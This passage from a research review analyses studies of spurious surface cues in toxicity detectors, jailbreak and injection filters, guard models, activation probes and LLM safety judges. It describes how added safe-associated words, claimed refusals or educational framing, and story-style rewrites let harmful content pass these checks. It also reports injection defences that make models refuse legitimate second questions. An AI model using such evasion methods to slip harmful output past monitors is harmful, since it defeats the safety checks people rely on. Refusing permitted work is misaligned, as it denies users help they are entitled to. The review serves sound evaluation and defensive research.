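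The detector trained on relabelled data scored slightly worse on the original test set. That score is hard to interpret because the test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the original training labels, so a detector that avoids those mistakes loses points.

### Why balancing single words may not be enough

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested whether removing a correlation from the data also removes it from the model. They studied tasks other than toxicity detection, choosing ones in which no single word should reveal the answer, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another or whether two questions are duplicates. Datasets for these tasks still contain words that strongly predict the label. In one, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 training examples labelled "contradiction" and in only 13 with another label.

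The researchers kept all the examples but weighted some more heavily in training. They chose the weights to make each label about equally common among examples containing any given word, for thousands of words at once. In the duplicate-question data, the average gap between a label's share and an equal share fell from 0.154 to 0.047.

They then trained new models and compared their performance on test examples that had the usual label for a word they contained with their performance on examples that had an unusual one. A model that had not learned the word cues should do about equally well on both groups. On two of three datasets, the models still did better on the usual labels, by margins that would arise by chance less than once in 80,000 trials. On the third, the evidence of bias in such models had been weak from the start. Small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were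 biased on all three datasets, so the bias did not come only from the text used in earlier training. These tests give strong evidence that some bias remained but do not measure its size.

One likely reason is that reweighting strengthened other cues. In the data with "nobody", the average gap for two-word phrases rose from 0.059 to 0.122. This could happen because balancing "nobody" alone across the three labels would require giving each of the 13 exceptions about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. Any phrase that happened to occur in several of those exceptions would then look like strong evidence for their labels. A model also learns less from 13 examples than from 2,368 varied ones, however heavily the 13 are weighted. New examples, such as Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, can add some of the missing variety.

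### What studies from 2026 found

Detectors fine-tuned on comments still learn identity terms as cues for toxicity. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection. The overall error rate was 5.35 percent, but the rate on comments that mentioned white people was about 20 percentage points higher than on comments that mentioned no group. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for shortcuts in the same collection.

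Surana then gave more weight to rare combinations of group and label, which moved errors around more than it removed them. The table shows how often a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one:

| Comparison | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic with no group against harmless mentioning white people | 78% | 88% |
| Toxic mentioning white people against harmless with no group | 95% | 83% |

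Reweighting did not make the detector better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group, and it produced more confident mistakes. The share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5 to 10.4 percent, or from about 1 comment to 19.

General-purpose language models prompted to act as classifiers show a different pattern. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models from Chinese companies in September 2026. They filled each of 421 short templates from HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, with the names of seven groups, so that only the name differed. Each model averaged at least 95 percent accuracy across hateful and harmless statements in the full suite, but changing the name changed the verdict on 0.9 to 10.5 percent of the hateful templates, depending on the model.

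The clearest problem was that models missed hate against women. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often described a statement as personal dislike when it was about women and as an attack on a group when it was about, for example, transgender people. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gaps shrank to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but both reductions were small enough to be chance. Fine-tuned detectors had a similar gap in 2021.

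On HateCheck, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on slurs that members of the group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the same templates for every group, the gap was 3.6 percentage points. An evaluator who compared only the raw rates would have blamed the group's name for errors that mostly came from the slurs.

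### Length has received much less attention

Of these toxicity studies, only Dixon and colleagues' dealt with length, and they did not measure its effect separately. Tweets and HateCheck's templates are too short to reveal much about how detectors treat long texts. Serrano and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to much longer texts. Baillargeon and Lamontagne note that researchers have "seldom" explored length as a spurious cue. Their experiments and Schoch and Ji's show that language models can easily learn to use length as a cue, but they tested tasks other than toxicity detection.

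A detector that learned a length cue from the Wikipedia comments would be too lenient with long comments, whereas one trained on the long jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now* could be too strict with them.

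## Which surface cues have jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors learned?

Jailbreaks try to get past a model's safety training, while prompt injections plant instructions in material that the model reads. Detectors for these attacks have learned to use single words as cues, as toxicity detectors did, but also sentence patterns and the position of an instruction in a prompt. It isn't always obvious which of these cues are spurious. If someone puts a request for a cake recipe inside a well-known jailbreak template, the template is irrelevant to detecting harmful requests but relevant to detecting attempted jailbreaks.

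### Sentence patterns in activation probes

Several research groups have proposed activation probes for detecting harmful prompts and reported near-perfect accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether such probes recognise harm. They trained probes on seven open models' activations at the last token of each prompt. Each training set combined harmful requests, from a collection such as AdvBench, with ordinary instructions or questions, from a collection such as Alpaca.

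On new prompts from the same collections, the probes scored above 98 percent. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84 and 100 percent, mostly above 95. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a probe recognises harm, although the result doesn't prove that the probes also relied on words. Activations from a model's first layer, where it has done very little processing, were enough to score 94 to 98 percent.

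The probes did much worse on unfamiliar collections. After training on Alpaca and one of two other harmful collections, they caught 0 to 43 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that recognises harm should let the rewritten requests through. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the sentence structure. The table shows accuracy for probes that learned ordinary prompts from Alpaca:

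| Model | Harmful collection | Original test data | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

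In every collection tested, accuracy on the harmless rewrites was 63 to 91 percentage points lower than on the original data. The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these rewrites. GPT-4o may have left a few of them objectionable, but that could hardly explain so many flags. Results changed little when the probes used logistic regression or a small neural network instead of a support vector machine.

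The paraphrases had the same harmless meaning as the rewrites but got very different verdicts, so the probes were responding to something other than harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes responded mainly to "instructional patterns", meaning the structure and phrasing of a request. That is probably right, but paraphrasing changes vocabulary as well as structure, can change length, and gives every text GPT-4o's style.

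Paraphrasing may also have removed oddities from the rewrites. The researchers had told GPT-4o to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the harmful words, and one of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A probe might react to the phrase's resemblance to a harmful one or to its lack of sense, and a paraphrase would probably remove both cues.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of length. The harmless rewrites were as long as the harmful originals, so length could be one of the patterns that misled the probes. The paraphrases may also have differed in length as well as structure. A cleaner test would paraphrase each rewrite twice, once at the same length and once at the typical length of an Alpaca prompt.

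The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test suite with questions such as how to kill a Python process. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, probes flagged only 5 to 21 percent of ordinary instructions. The researchers attribute the XSTest errors to trigger words such as "kill". But XSTest's prompts are also short questions, which may contribute to the errors, and the researchers did not report results for the same questions with milder verbs.

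### Keywords in guard models

Developers often use language models to write training examples for guard models, and those examples tend to follow patterns. In WildGuard's training data, harmless prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word w goes with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

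This quantity, local mutual information, is high for words that are both common and much more frequent under one label. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful. A word that appears in 10 percent of prompts, 90 percent of them harmful, scores 0.09 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.053. A word that appears in 0.1 percent of prompts, all of them harmful, scores only 0.0007. The measure therefore favours common words whose meanings have little to do with harm. In WildGuard's data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", while verbs such as "write" and "create" were associated with harmful prompts.

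The researchers then gave WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard random strings of harm-associated words. Both guards generally flagged more of these strings as the strings got longer, and flagged them more often than strings of random words. This is weak evidence of a fault, since it isn't clear whether a guard should flag a meaningless string of harm-associated words.

In a second test, the researchers added words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard missed 20 of the altered prompts (about 3 percent), and NemoGuard missed 135 (about 20 percent). Based on their published recall, WildGuard would have missed about 5 of the unaltered prompts (about 1 percent) and NemoGuard about 40 (about 6 percent).

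Tasawong and colleagues also compared WildGuard's performance on six benchmarks with the keywords in each. They report precision, the share of flagged prompts that are truly harmful, which ranged from 98.4 percent on XSTest to 39.9 percent on ORBench. Precision depends partly on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, so false positive rates are easier to compare. For three of the benchmarks, the published figures imply these rates:

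| Harmless prompts from | Words typical of safe prompts | Words typical of harmful prompts | WildGuard's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33% | 17% | – |
| XSTest | 29% | 13% | 1% |
| WildGuard's own test set | 18% | 28% | 5% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% | 31% | 45% |

WildGuard did best on test sets whose harmless prompts closely matched the vocabulary of its harmless training examples, and far worse on the others. But keywords cannot explain the whole difference, because the harmless prompts in WildGuard's own test set contain almost as many harm-associated words as those in JailbreakBench, yet WildGuard flagged few of them. JailbreakBench's harmless requests are also designed to cover the same topics as its harmful ones, which makes them hard to classify for reasons other than keywords.

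To reduce the reliance on keywords, the researchers shuffled each prompt's words, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords. They scored the shuffled version and subtracted part of that score from the score of the original. Lu and colleagues had used a similar subtraction on swear words in toxicity detection. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks at the strongest setting:

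| WildGuard | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| Less reliance on harm-associated words | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Less reliance on safe-associated words | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as moving a threshold would. F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 79.6 to 80.8 at best. The words that misled WildGuard on some prompts had helped it on others, and subtracting their effect gave it no better evidence.

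### Trigger words and security topics in injection filters

An external filter is a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the language model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five such filters on about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. They then removed those trigger words and ran the 113 prompts again. The table shows how often each filter raised a false alarm:

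| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Lakera Guard flagged the 113 prompts with trigger words 49 percentage points more often than ordinary prompts, the largest gap of any filter tested. Removing the trigger words lowered its flag rate by only about 11 points, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the two sets of prompts.

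These percentages imply that removing the words eliminated 11 of Prompt Guard 2's 13 false alarms, 34 of ProtectAI's 61, 12 of Lakera's 66, 9 of FMOPS's 98 and 1 of deepset's 99. The words were thus the main cause of false alarms for Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI. The deepset and FMOPS filters, which were trained on the same public dataset, flagged about two thirds of ordinary harmless prompts anyway, so a trigger word could add little.

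As a control, Li and colleagues also inserted a random technical term instead of a trigger word. They report that these terms did not raise the false-alarm rate, but their tables contain no figures for this comparison.

Some of the other false alarms may come from the subject of the prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained several injection detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about topics such as security, system prompts and AI behaviour. Their best detector reached an F1 of 0.988 on its ordinary test set and flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts there. But it flagged 31 percent of 872 harmless prompts selected by topic from public collections, and 48 percent of 600 prompts written to be especially confusing.

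People who ask how an attack works often use the same words as people who carry one out, so keyword matching can mistake their questions for attacks. A simple keyword filter caught only 3.5 percent of the attacks in the ordinary test set and raised no false alarms there, but it flagged 23 percent of the harmless prompts on security topics.

Changing the threshold would not solve the problem. In one training run, the best detector scored 32 percent of the harmless prompts on security topics at 0.9 or higher and 63 percent at 0.1 or lower, with very few in between. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, each trained five times. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10 percent of the 872 prompts from public collections.

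Changes in layout made the false alarms more frequent. The researchers took 333 of the harmless prompts on security topics and made three versions of each: one wrapped in a data format, one surrounded by other text, and one preceded by a line resembling a system instruction. The best detector flagged 81 percent of these versions, compared with 38 percent of the full set of unaltered prompts. The added instruction may have made some prompts resemble real attacks, which would make those false alarms more reasonable than the others.

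Ordinary subject matter can also trigger a detector. A classifier based on counts of words and word pairs wrongly flagged 25 percent of passages from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, but at most about 1 percent of medical, financial or programming texts. Similarly, two detectors in Heimann and colleagues' tests flagged every contract.

Two classifiers that Shire and Kim had not trained for this task, Prompt Guard 2 and a small version of Llama Guard 3, flagged only 15 and 18 percent of the harmless prompts on security topics, but they also caught 37 and 42 percent of the attacks. Their lower false positive rates may mean that they rely less on attack vocabulary, or only that they flag less overall.

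### Position in models trained to resist injection

Developers can also train the language model itself to ignore injected instructions, without a separate classifier. StruQ and SecAlign do this by fine-tuning the model on examples that contain attacks. The injected instruction in these examples usually comes after the legitimate one, so the model may learn to ignore whatever comes later.

Li and colleagues tested this with pairs of unrelated, harmless exam questions in a single prompt. They counted a question as refused if they could not extract an answer to it from the response. These are the results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects:

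| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

On 100 harder science questions, the defended models refused the second question 34 to 74 percent of the time, and the undefended ones 8 to 16 percent.

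The Llama results are less striking than they look because the researchers put the first question in the user's message and the second in a separate slot labelled as input. StruQ and SecAlign train models to treat the content of such a slot as data and not follow instructions in it. A defended model that ignores the second question is therefore doing roughly what its developers intended, even though the researchers asked for both answers in the system message.

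The Mistral prompts do not have this problem. Both questions were in one message with a request to answer both, and nothing suggested that the second came from someone else. The results from the defended Mistral models are therefore better evidence of a learned position cue.

In a follow-up test, the researchers gave Mistral 173 sets of five questions, one set at a time. The undefended model answered at least 98 percent at every position. The version with StruQ answered all of the first questions, but only 61, 60, 56 and 55 percent of those at positions two to five. Most of the decline came between the first and second questions, so the defended model doesn't seem to become steadily more likely to treat text as suspect towards the end of a prompt.

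When the StruQ model did answer, it was nearly as accurate on later questions as on the first. It got 47 percent of the first questions right, and dividing its accuracy by its response rate gives about 44 percent for the second question and 42 percent for the fifth. But it often stopped after one answer, and Llama with StruQ also gave much shorter answers than the undefended model. Training a model to obey one instruction and ignore the next may have taught it that one answer is enough, so some of these "refusals" may be unfinished responses.

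Trigger words affected the fine-tuned models less consistently. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether the 113 harmless prompts were injections, undefended Llama wrongly flagged 7 percent and undefended Mistral 3 percent. StruQ raised these rates to 12 and 15 percent. SecAlign raised Llama's rate to 16 percent but lowered Mistral's to zero.

Li and colleagues also found that models with fine-tuned defences scored lower on science, mathematics and general knowledge. They take this as evidence that the defences generalise poorly to unfamiliar topics, but they did not compare these scores with scores on familiar topics, so the losses could just as well come from shorter answers or a general decline in ability.

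### Does the fault lie in the task or in the training?

Wang and colleagues tested whether detectors rely on surface cues because harm is too hard to recognise from a prompt. They asked three of the models whose activations they had probed to classify prompts directly. The models correctly labelled 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8 percent of the ordinary instructions. They could evidently make the distinction, so the probes failed on unfamiliar data because of how the researchers had trained them. The published results do not cover the harmless rewrites, however, so we cannot tell from them whether the same sentence patterns would also mislead a model that answers directly.

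General-purpose models did well against commercial detectors too. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, presented a benchmark called BELLS. It includes 330 plainly harmful requests, 330 harmless ones and thousands of jailbreaks. In early 2025, they compared five specialised systems with six general models that they simply told to label each prompt as harmful or benign. One of their tables appears to have its two detection columns swapped, judging by their separate results for each type of harm. Some of the results, with the columns corrected, are:

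| System | Jailbreaks detected | Direct harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost no harmful requests made directly, which suggests that it detects the form of a jailbreak. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about the study, reports that specialised systems also flagged harmless questions in jailbreak templates, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

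Mariaccia and colleagues ranked the systems by a single score:

BELLS score = ¼ × jailbreaks detected + ¼ × direct requests detected + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised systems. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, just below the lowest-ranked general model at 0.825. But NeMo is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage because it had helped to label the data.

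Some of the specialised systems also did poorly in the comparison. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard miss direct harmful requests, as expected, because developers built them to detect jailbreaks and injections. Still, an operator who relied on either one to catch all misuse would be badly protected.

A larger successor gives a more mixed result. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers and tested three tasks separately:

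| Task | System | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Direct harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard (specialised) | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Prompt injections | gpt-oss-120b (general) | 69.2% | 2.6% |

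On direct harmful requests, the difference between the best specialised and general systems was small enough to be due to chance. A specialised classifier can therefore do this task well, even if it is much smaller than a general system. Qwen3Guard's smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, caught 92.7 percent of the harmful requests and flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones.

The specialised systems did much worse when harmless requests looked like jailbreaks. Their median false positive rate on the jailbreak test was 50.4 percent, against 14.2 percent for general models. Waibl and colleagues counted a harmless request in a jailbreak template as harmless. A company that sells a jailbreak detector might count it as an attack, which would make many of these false alarms correct detections. Flagging these requests would be a reasonable way to find users who are testing a system's defences,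 but an operator who wants to block only harmful requests would get far too many flags.

The prompt-injection results are harder to interpret. PIGuard beat every general model by more than 20 percentage points, but Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models whether each prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. An instruction to ignore the developer and write a poem is an injection, but a model could fairly call it harmless. The researchers say a more specific question might narrow the gap.

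These results suggest that the errors come more from training than from the task itself, at least for direct harmful requests. Qwen3Guard was trained on examples of harmful and harmless content, and it classifies content well. Detectors trained mainly on known attacks learn the form of an attack, so they flag harmless text that has that form and miss harmful requests that don't. Specialised training can therefore work if its examples and labels match what the operator wants to catch.

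General models are also affected by surface cues. The best ones flagged very few ordinary harmless requests, but about one in seven of the harmless requests in the jailbreak test. Newer versions usually raised fewer false alarms on that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6 percent of its harmless requests and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4 percent, with almost the same detection rate. General models also missed harmful requests in unusual forms. The median model detected only about 10 percent of those drawn in ASCII art, which makes letters out of other characters.

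One general model may have relied on the style of the test data. In an early run, a small Mistral model detected about 97 percent of harmful content, far more than the others. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the examples. After they paraphrased those examples, the small model's detection rate fell to 94 percent, while the other systems' rates did not change much. They did not test directly whether the model was responding to Mistral's style, but the result is another reason for caution about the GPT-4o paraphrases in the probe experiment, since paraphrasing can introduce GPT-4o's own style while removing the original one.

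The wording of the instruction given to the model also affects accuracy. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9 percent of direct requests correctly with a one-line instruction, but only 86.1 percent with a longer one that mentioned usage policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved with the longer instruction, from 74.5 to 84.5 percent.

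## Do formatting, tone and stock phrases change a safety verdict?

Jailbreak and injection detectors pick up surface cues in prompts, such as question marks and trigger words. Replies also have surface features, such as a list or story format, an apology, a lecture or a stock refusal at the start. A safety judge that favours one of these styles can rate one model as safer than another that gives out the same harmful information.

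Researchers test whether presentation affects a safety verdict by changing how a reply is presented while keeping its harmful content. Some have a language model rewrite the reply, which produces natural text but also changes the length and vocabulary. Others add a fixed sentence before or after the reply and leave the original words unchanged. Any change in the verdict must then come from the added sentence or from the judge's inconsistency.

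### How often does a judge disagree with itself?

A language model judge can change its verdict on the same reply even at temperature zero, the setting that makes it always choose the most probable word instead of choosing partly at random. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) reran 11 judges on the same safety comparisons at this setting, and between 0 and 5.7 percent of the verdicts changed. They attribute this partly to servers that process requests in batches, which introduces tiny numerical differences between runs. Those differences can decide the verdict when a judge assigns two answers about the same probability.

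Newer judges vary just as much. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four of them ten times each on comparisons of general quality, also at temperature zero. Flip rates ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flips were concentrated in close calls. On items where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once, its flip rate was about 40 percent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI judges at the default temperature on pairs of replies chosen to be close in quality. The judges differed from their own majority verdict 13.6 percent of the time, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95 percent probability.

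Random changes in a judge's verdicts mostly cancel out over many replies. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its votes in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's rerun, but each model's win rate moved by only 0.5 points. A bias towards apologies does not cancel out if one model apologises more than another.

Before testing any change of style, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency for each judge in *Style Over Substance*. They had most judges score each unaltered reply three times, and they call the share of replies with differing verdicts the judge's noise floor. This is a cautious standard because three runs are more likely to include a disagreement than two. If a judge gives its less common verdict on a borderline reply with probability q, independently each time, two runs differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and three runs fail to agree with probability 3q(1 − q). A judge with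 a noise floor of 0.5 percent should therefore change only about 0.33 percent of its verdicts between two runs.

### Replies rewritten as lists, news and stories

Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 100 replies they had used to compare four safety judges, turning each into a bulleted list, a formal news text or a story. They told the model to keep the meaning, keywords and information. Human annotators then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals for all of the lists and stories and 99 percent of the news texts.

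The published rates correspond to these counts. Each cell gives the number of harmful replies missed out of 50, then the number of harmless replies flagged out of 50:

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |

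Storytelling raised the miss rate by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. (Eiras and colleagues report a 12-point increase for WildGuard in their text, but its miss rate rose from 2 to 12 percent.) Bullet points improved every judge's accuracy, but only by one or two replies in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

The HarmBench judge missed 12 more harmful replies as stories than in their original form, a rise that is unlikely to be due to chance. It had missed only 6 of the originals, so at most 6 replies can have gone from missed to caught, and even then chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2 percent of the time. ShieldGemma's rise of 10 is also probably real, unless more than 5 replies went from missed to caught. WildGuard missed 5 more, and chance would produce a change like that at least 6 percent of the time.

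The same three judges also flagged fewer harmless replies when these were rewritten as stories. Part of the effect is therefore that they flag stories less often in general, much as they would with a higher threshold. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged three more harmless replies.

Style may not be the only cause of the misses. In the one example that Eiras and colleagues print, the story is more than twice as long as the original, and most of the extra text is scenery and metaphor. Padding like this may dilute the harmful content and cause some of the misses. A fairer test of style would compare stories with plain rewrites of the same length.

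### Apologies and longer wording in comparisons

In many evaluations, a judge picks the safer of two replies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested how surface features affect such comparisons, using 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other risks. In one test, they paired each reply with a copy of itself that had an added feature, such as an opening apology, so the correct answer was always a tie. They report the net preference, the share of pairs in which the altered copy won minus the share in which the original won.

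A second test was closer to ordinary use. The replies in each pair came from two different models, and the researchers altered all the replies from one model to see how its share of wins changed. In both tests they averaged over the two orders of presentation, because judges also favour whichever reply comes first or second. These are the results for six of the 11 judges, in percentage points:

| Judge | Apology, copies | Apology, two models | Longer wording, copies | Longer wording, two models |
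|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

The largest preference for an apology was 97 points in the detailed results, or 98 percent in the paper's text. The apology was the only difference between the replies in each pair, so even a slight preference could settle every comparison. Suppose a judge scores both replies, calls a tie if the scores differ by less than 0.1, and adds 0.2 for an apology. If the replies are otherwise identical, adding an apology to one raises its share of wins from 0 to 100 percent. If the replies come from two models and their score differences are spread evenly from −2 to +2, adding an apology to the first model's replies raises its share of wins only from 47.5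 to 52.5 percent.

The two-model figures are therefore a better guide to how far apologies distort a leaderboard. They are still well above run-to-run variation, since no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points when the researchers reran it. A shift of 15 points could also exceed the real difference between two models.

Longer wording mattered much less. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had Command R make each reply more verbose without changing its meaning or adding information. Most of the judges that reacted to this in the copy test preferred the shorter version, and no judge's win rates shifted by more than 2.5 points in the two-model test. Earlier studies of general quality had found a preference for long answers, but they point out that the longer answers in those studies may also have been better. Their result is evidence against a strong length bias in these judges, but it may not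 apply to guard models that score one reply at a time, or to much longer texts.

They also tested a false citation and a closing offer of further help. Judges tended to disfavor responses with the citation, with net preferences from −48 to +2 in the copy test. The offer had little effect on win rates.

Agreement with human labels did not predict resistance to these features. Command R Plus was the most resistant judge but tied for the lowest agreement with human labels, at 62 percent. If most safe replies in a labelled test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by detecting apologies.

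Developers sometimes combine several judges into a jury and take the majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a jury of the larger models, a jury of the smaller models, and a tridge jury of three models chosen for their resistance to surface features, their agreement with people and their opposing biases. The third jury did best, but it still favoured apologies and was sensitive to the order of the replies. It also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its members using results from the same tests.

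A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology in the copy test. If three judges each choose the apologetic reply 70 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority chooses it 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78 percent of the time, so voting strengthens the bias.

### Added tone and added claims

Zhou and colleagues tested judges that label a single reply as safe or unsafe. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection of jailbreak results, then added six fixed passages to the harmful replies and three others to the refusals. A byte-by-byte check confirmed that the original replies were intact. For each judge, they report the share of initially correct verdicts that the added text turned into errors.

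Five of the additions only change the tone, for example with a disclaimer or a lecture. The other four make a claim, such as that the model is refusing or that the material is for teaching. The table shows the additions to harmful replies for five of the eight judges. GPT-4o-mini appears twice, with different grading instructions:

| Addition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, stricter instruction | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
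|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone: disclaimer | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Tone: ethical reflection | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Tone: imitation of reasoning | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tone: closing warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim: educational purpose | 1.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Claim: refusal | 19.9% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Noise floor | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

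The claimed refusal lowered GPT-4o-mini's unsafe recall from 97 to 78 percent, and the claimed educational purpose lowered Llama Guard 4's from 92 to 81 percent. Dilution probably doesn't explain these drops, because the closing warning also added harmless text but caused no new misses.

Of the nine additions, those that changed only the tone flipped 2.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7 percent of Llama Guard 4's, while those that made a claim flipped 6.2 and 5.3 percent. This difference depends on a few strong additions. Without the addition that claimed a refusal, claims would have flipped only about 1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, fewer than changes of tone did. Claims are therefore not always more misleading than tone, but each judge was sensitive to at least one claim.

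The two largest effects are far above the noise. The claimed refusal made GPT-4o-mini drop 58 correct "unsafe" verdicts and correct only 2 earlier misses. For Llama Guard 4 and the educational claim, the counts were 34 and 1. Taking the majority of three runs hardly helped GPT-4o-mini, whose error rate fell only from 19.9 to 18.2 percent. Llama Guard 4 made nearly all of its errors on every repeat. (Zhou and colleagues could not rerun that judge on the unaltered replies, so its noise floor comes from repeated verdicts on altered ones.)

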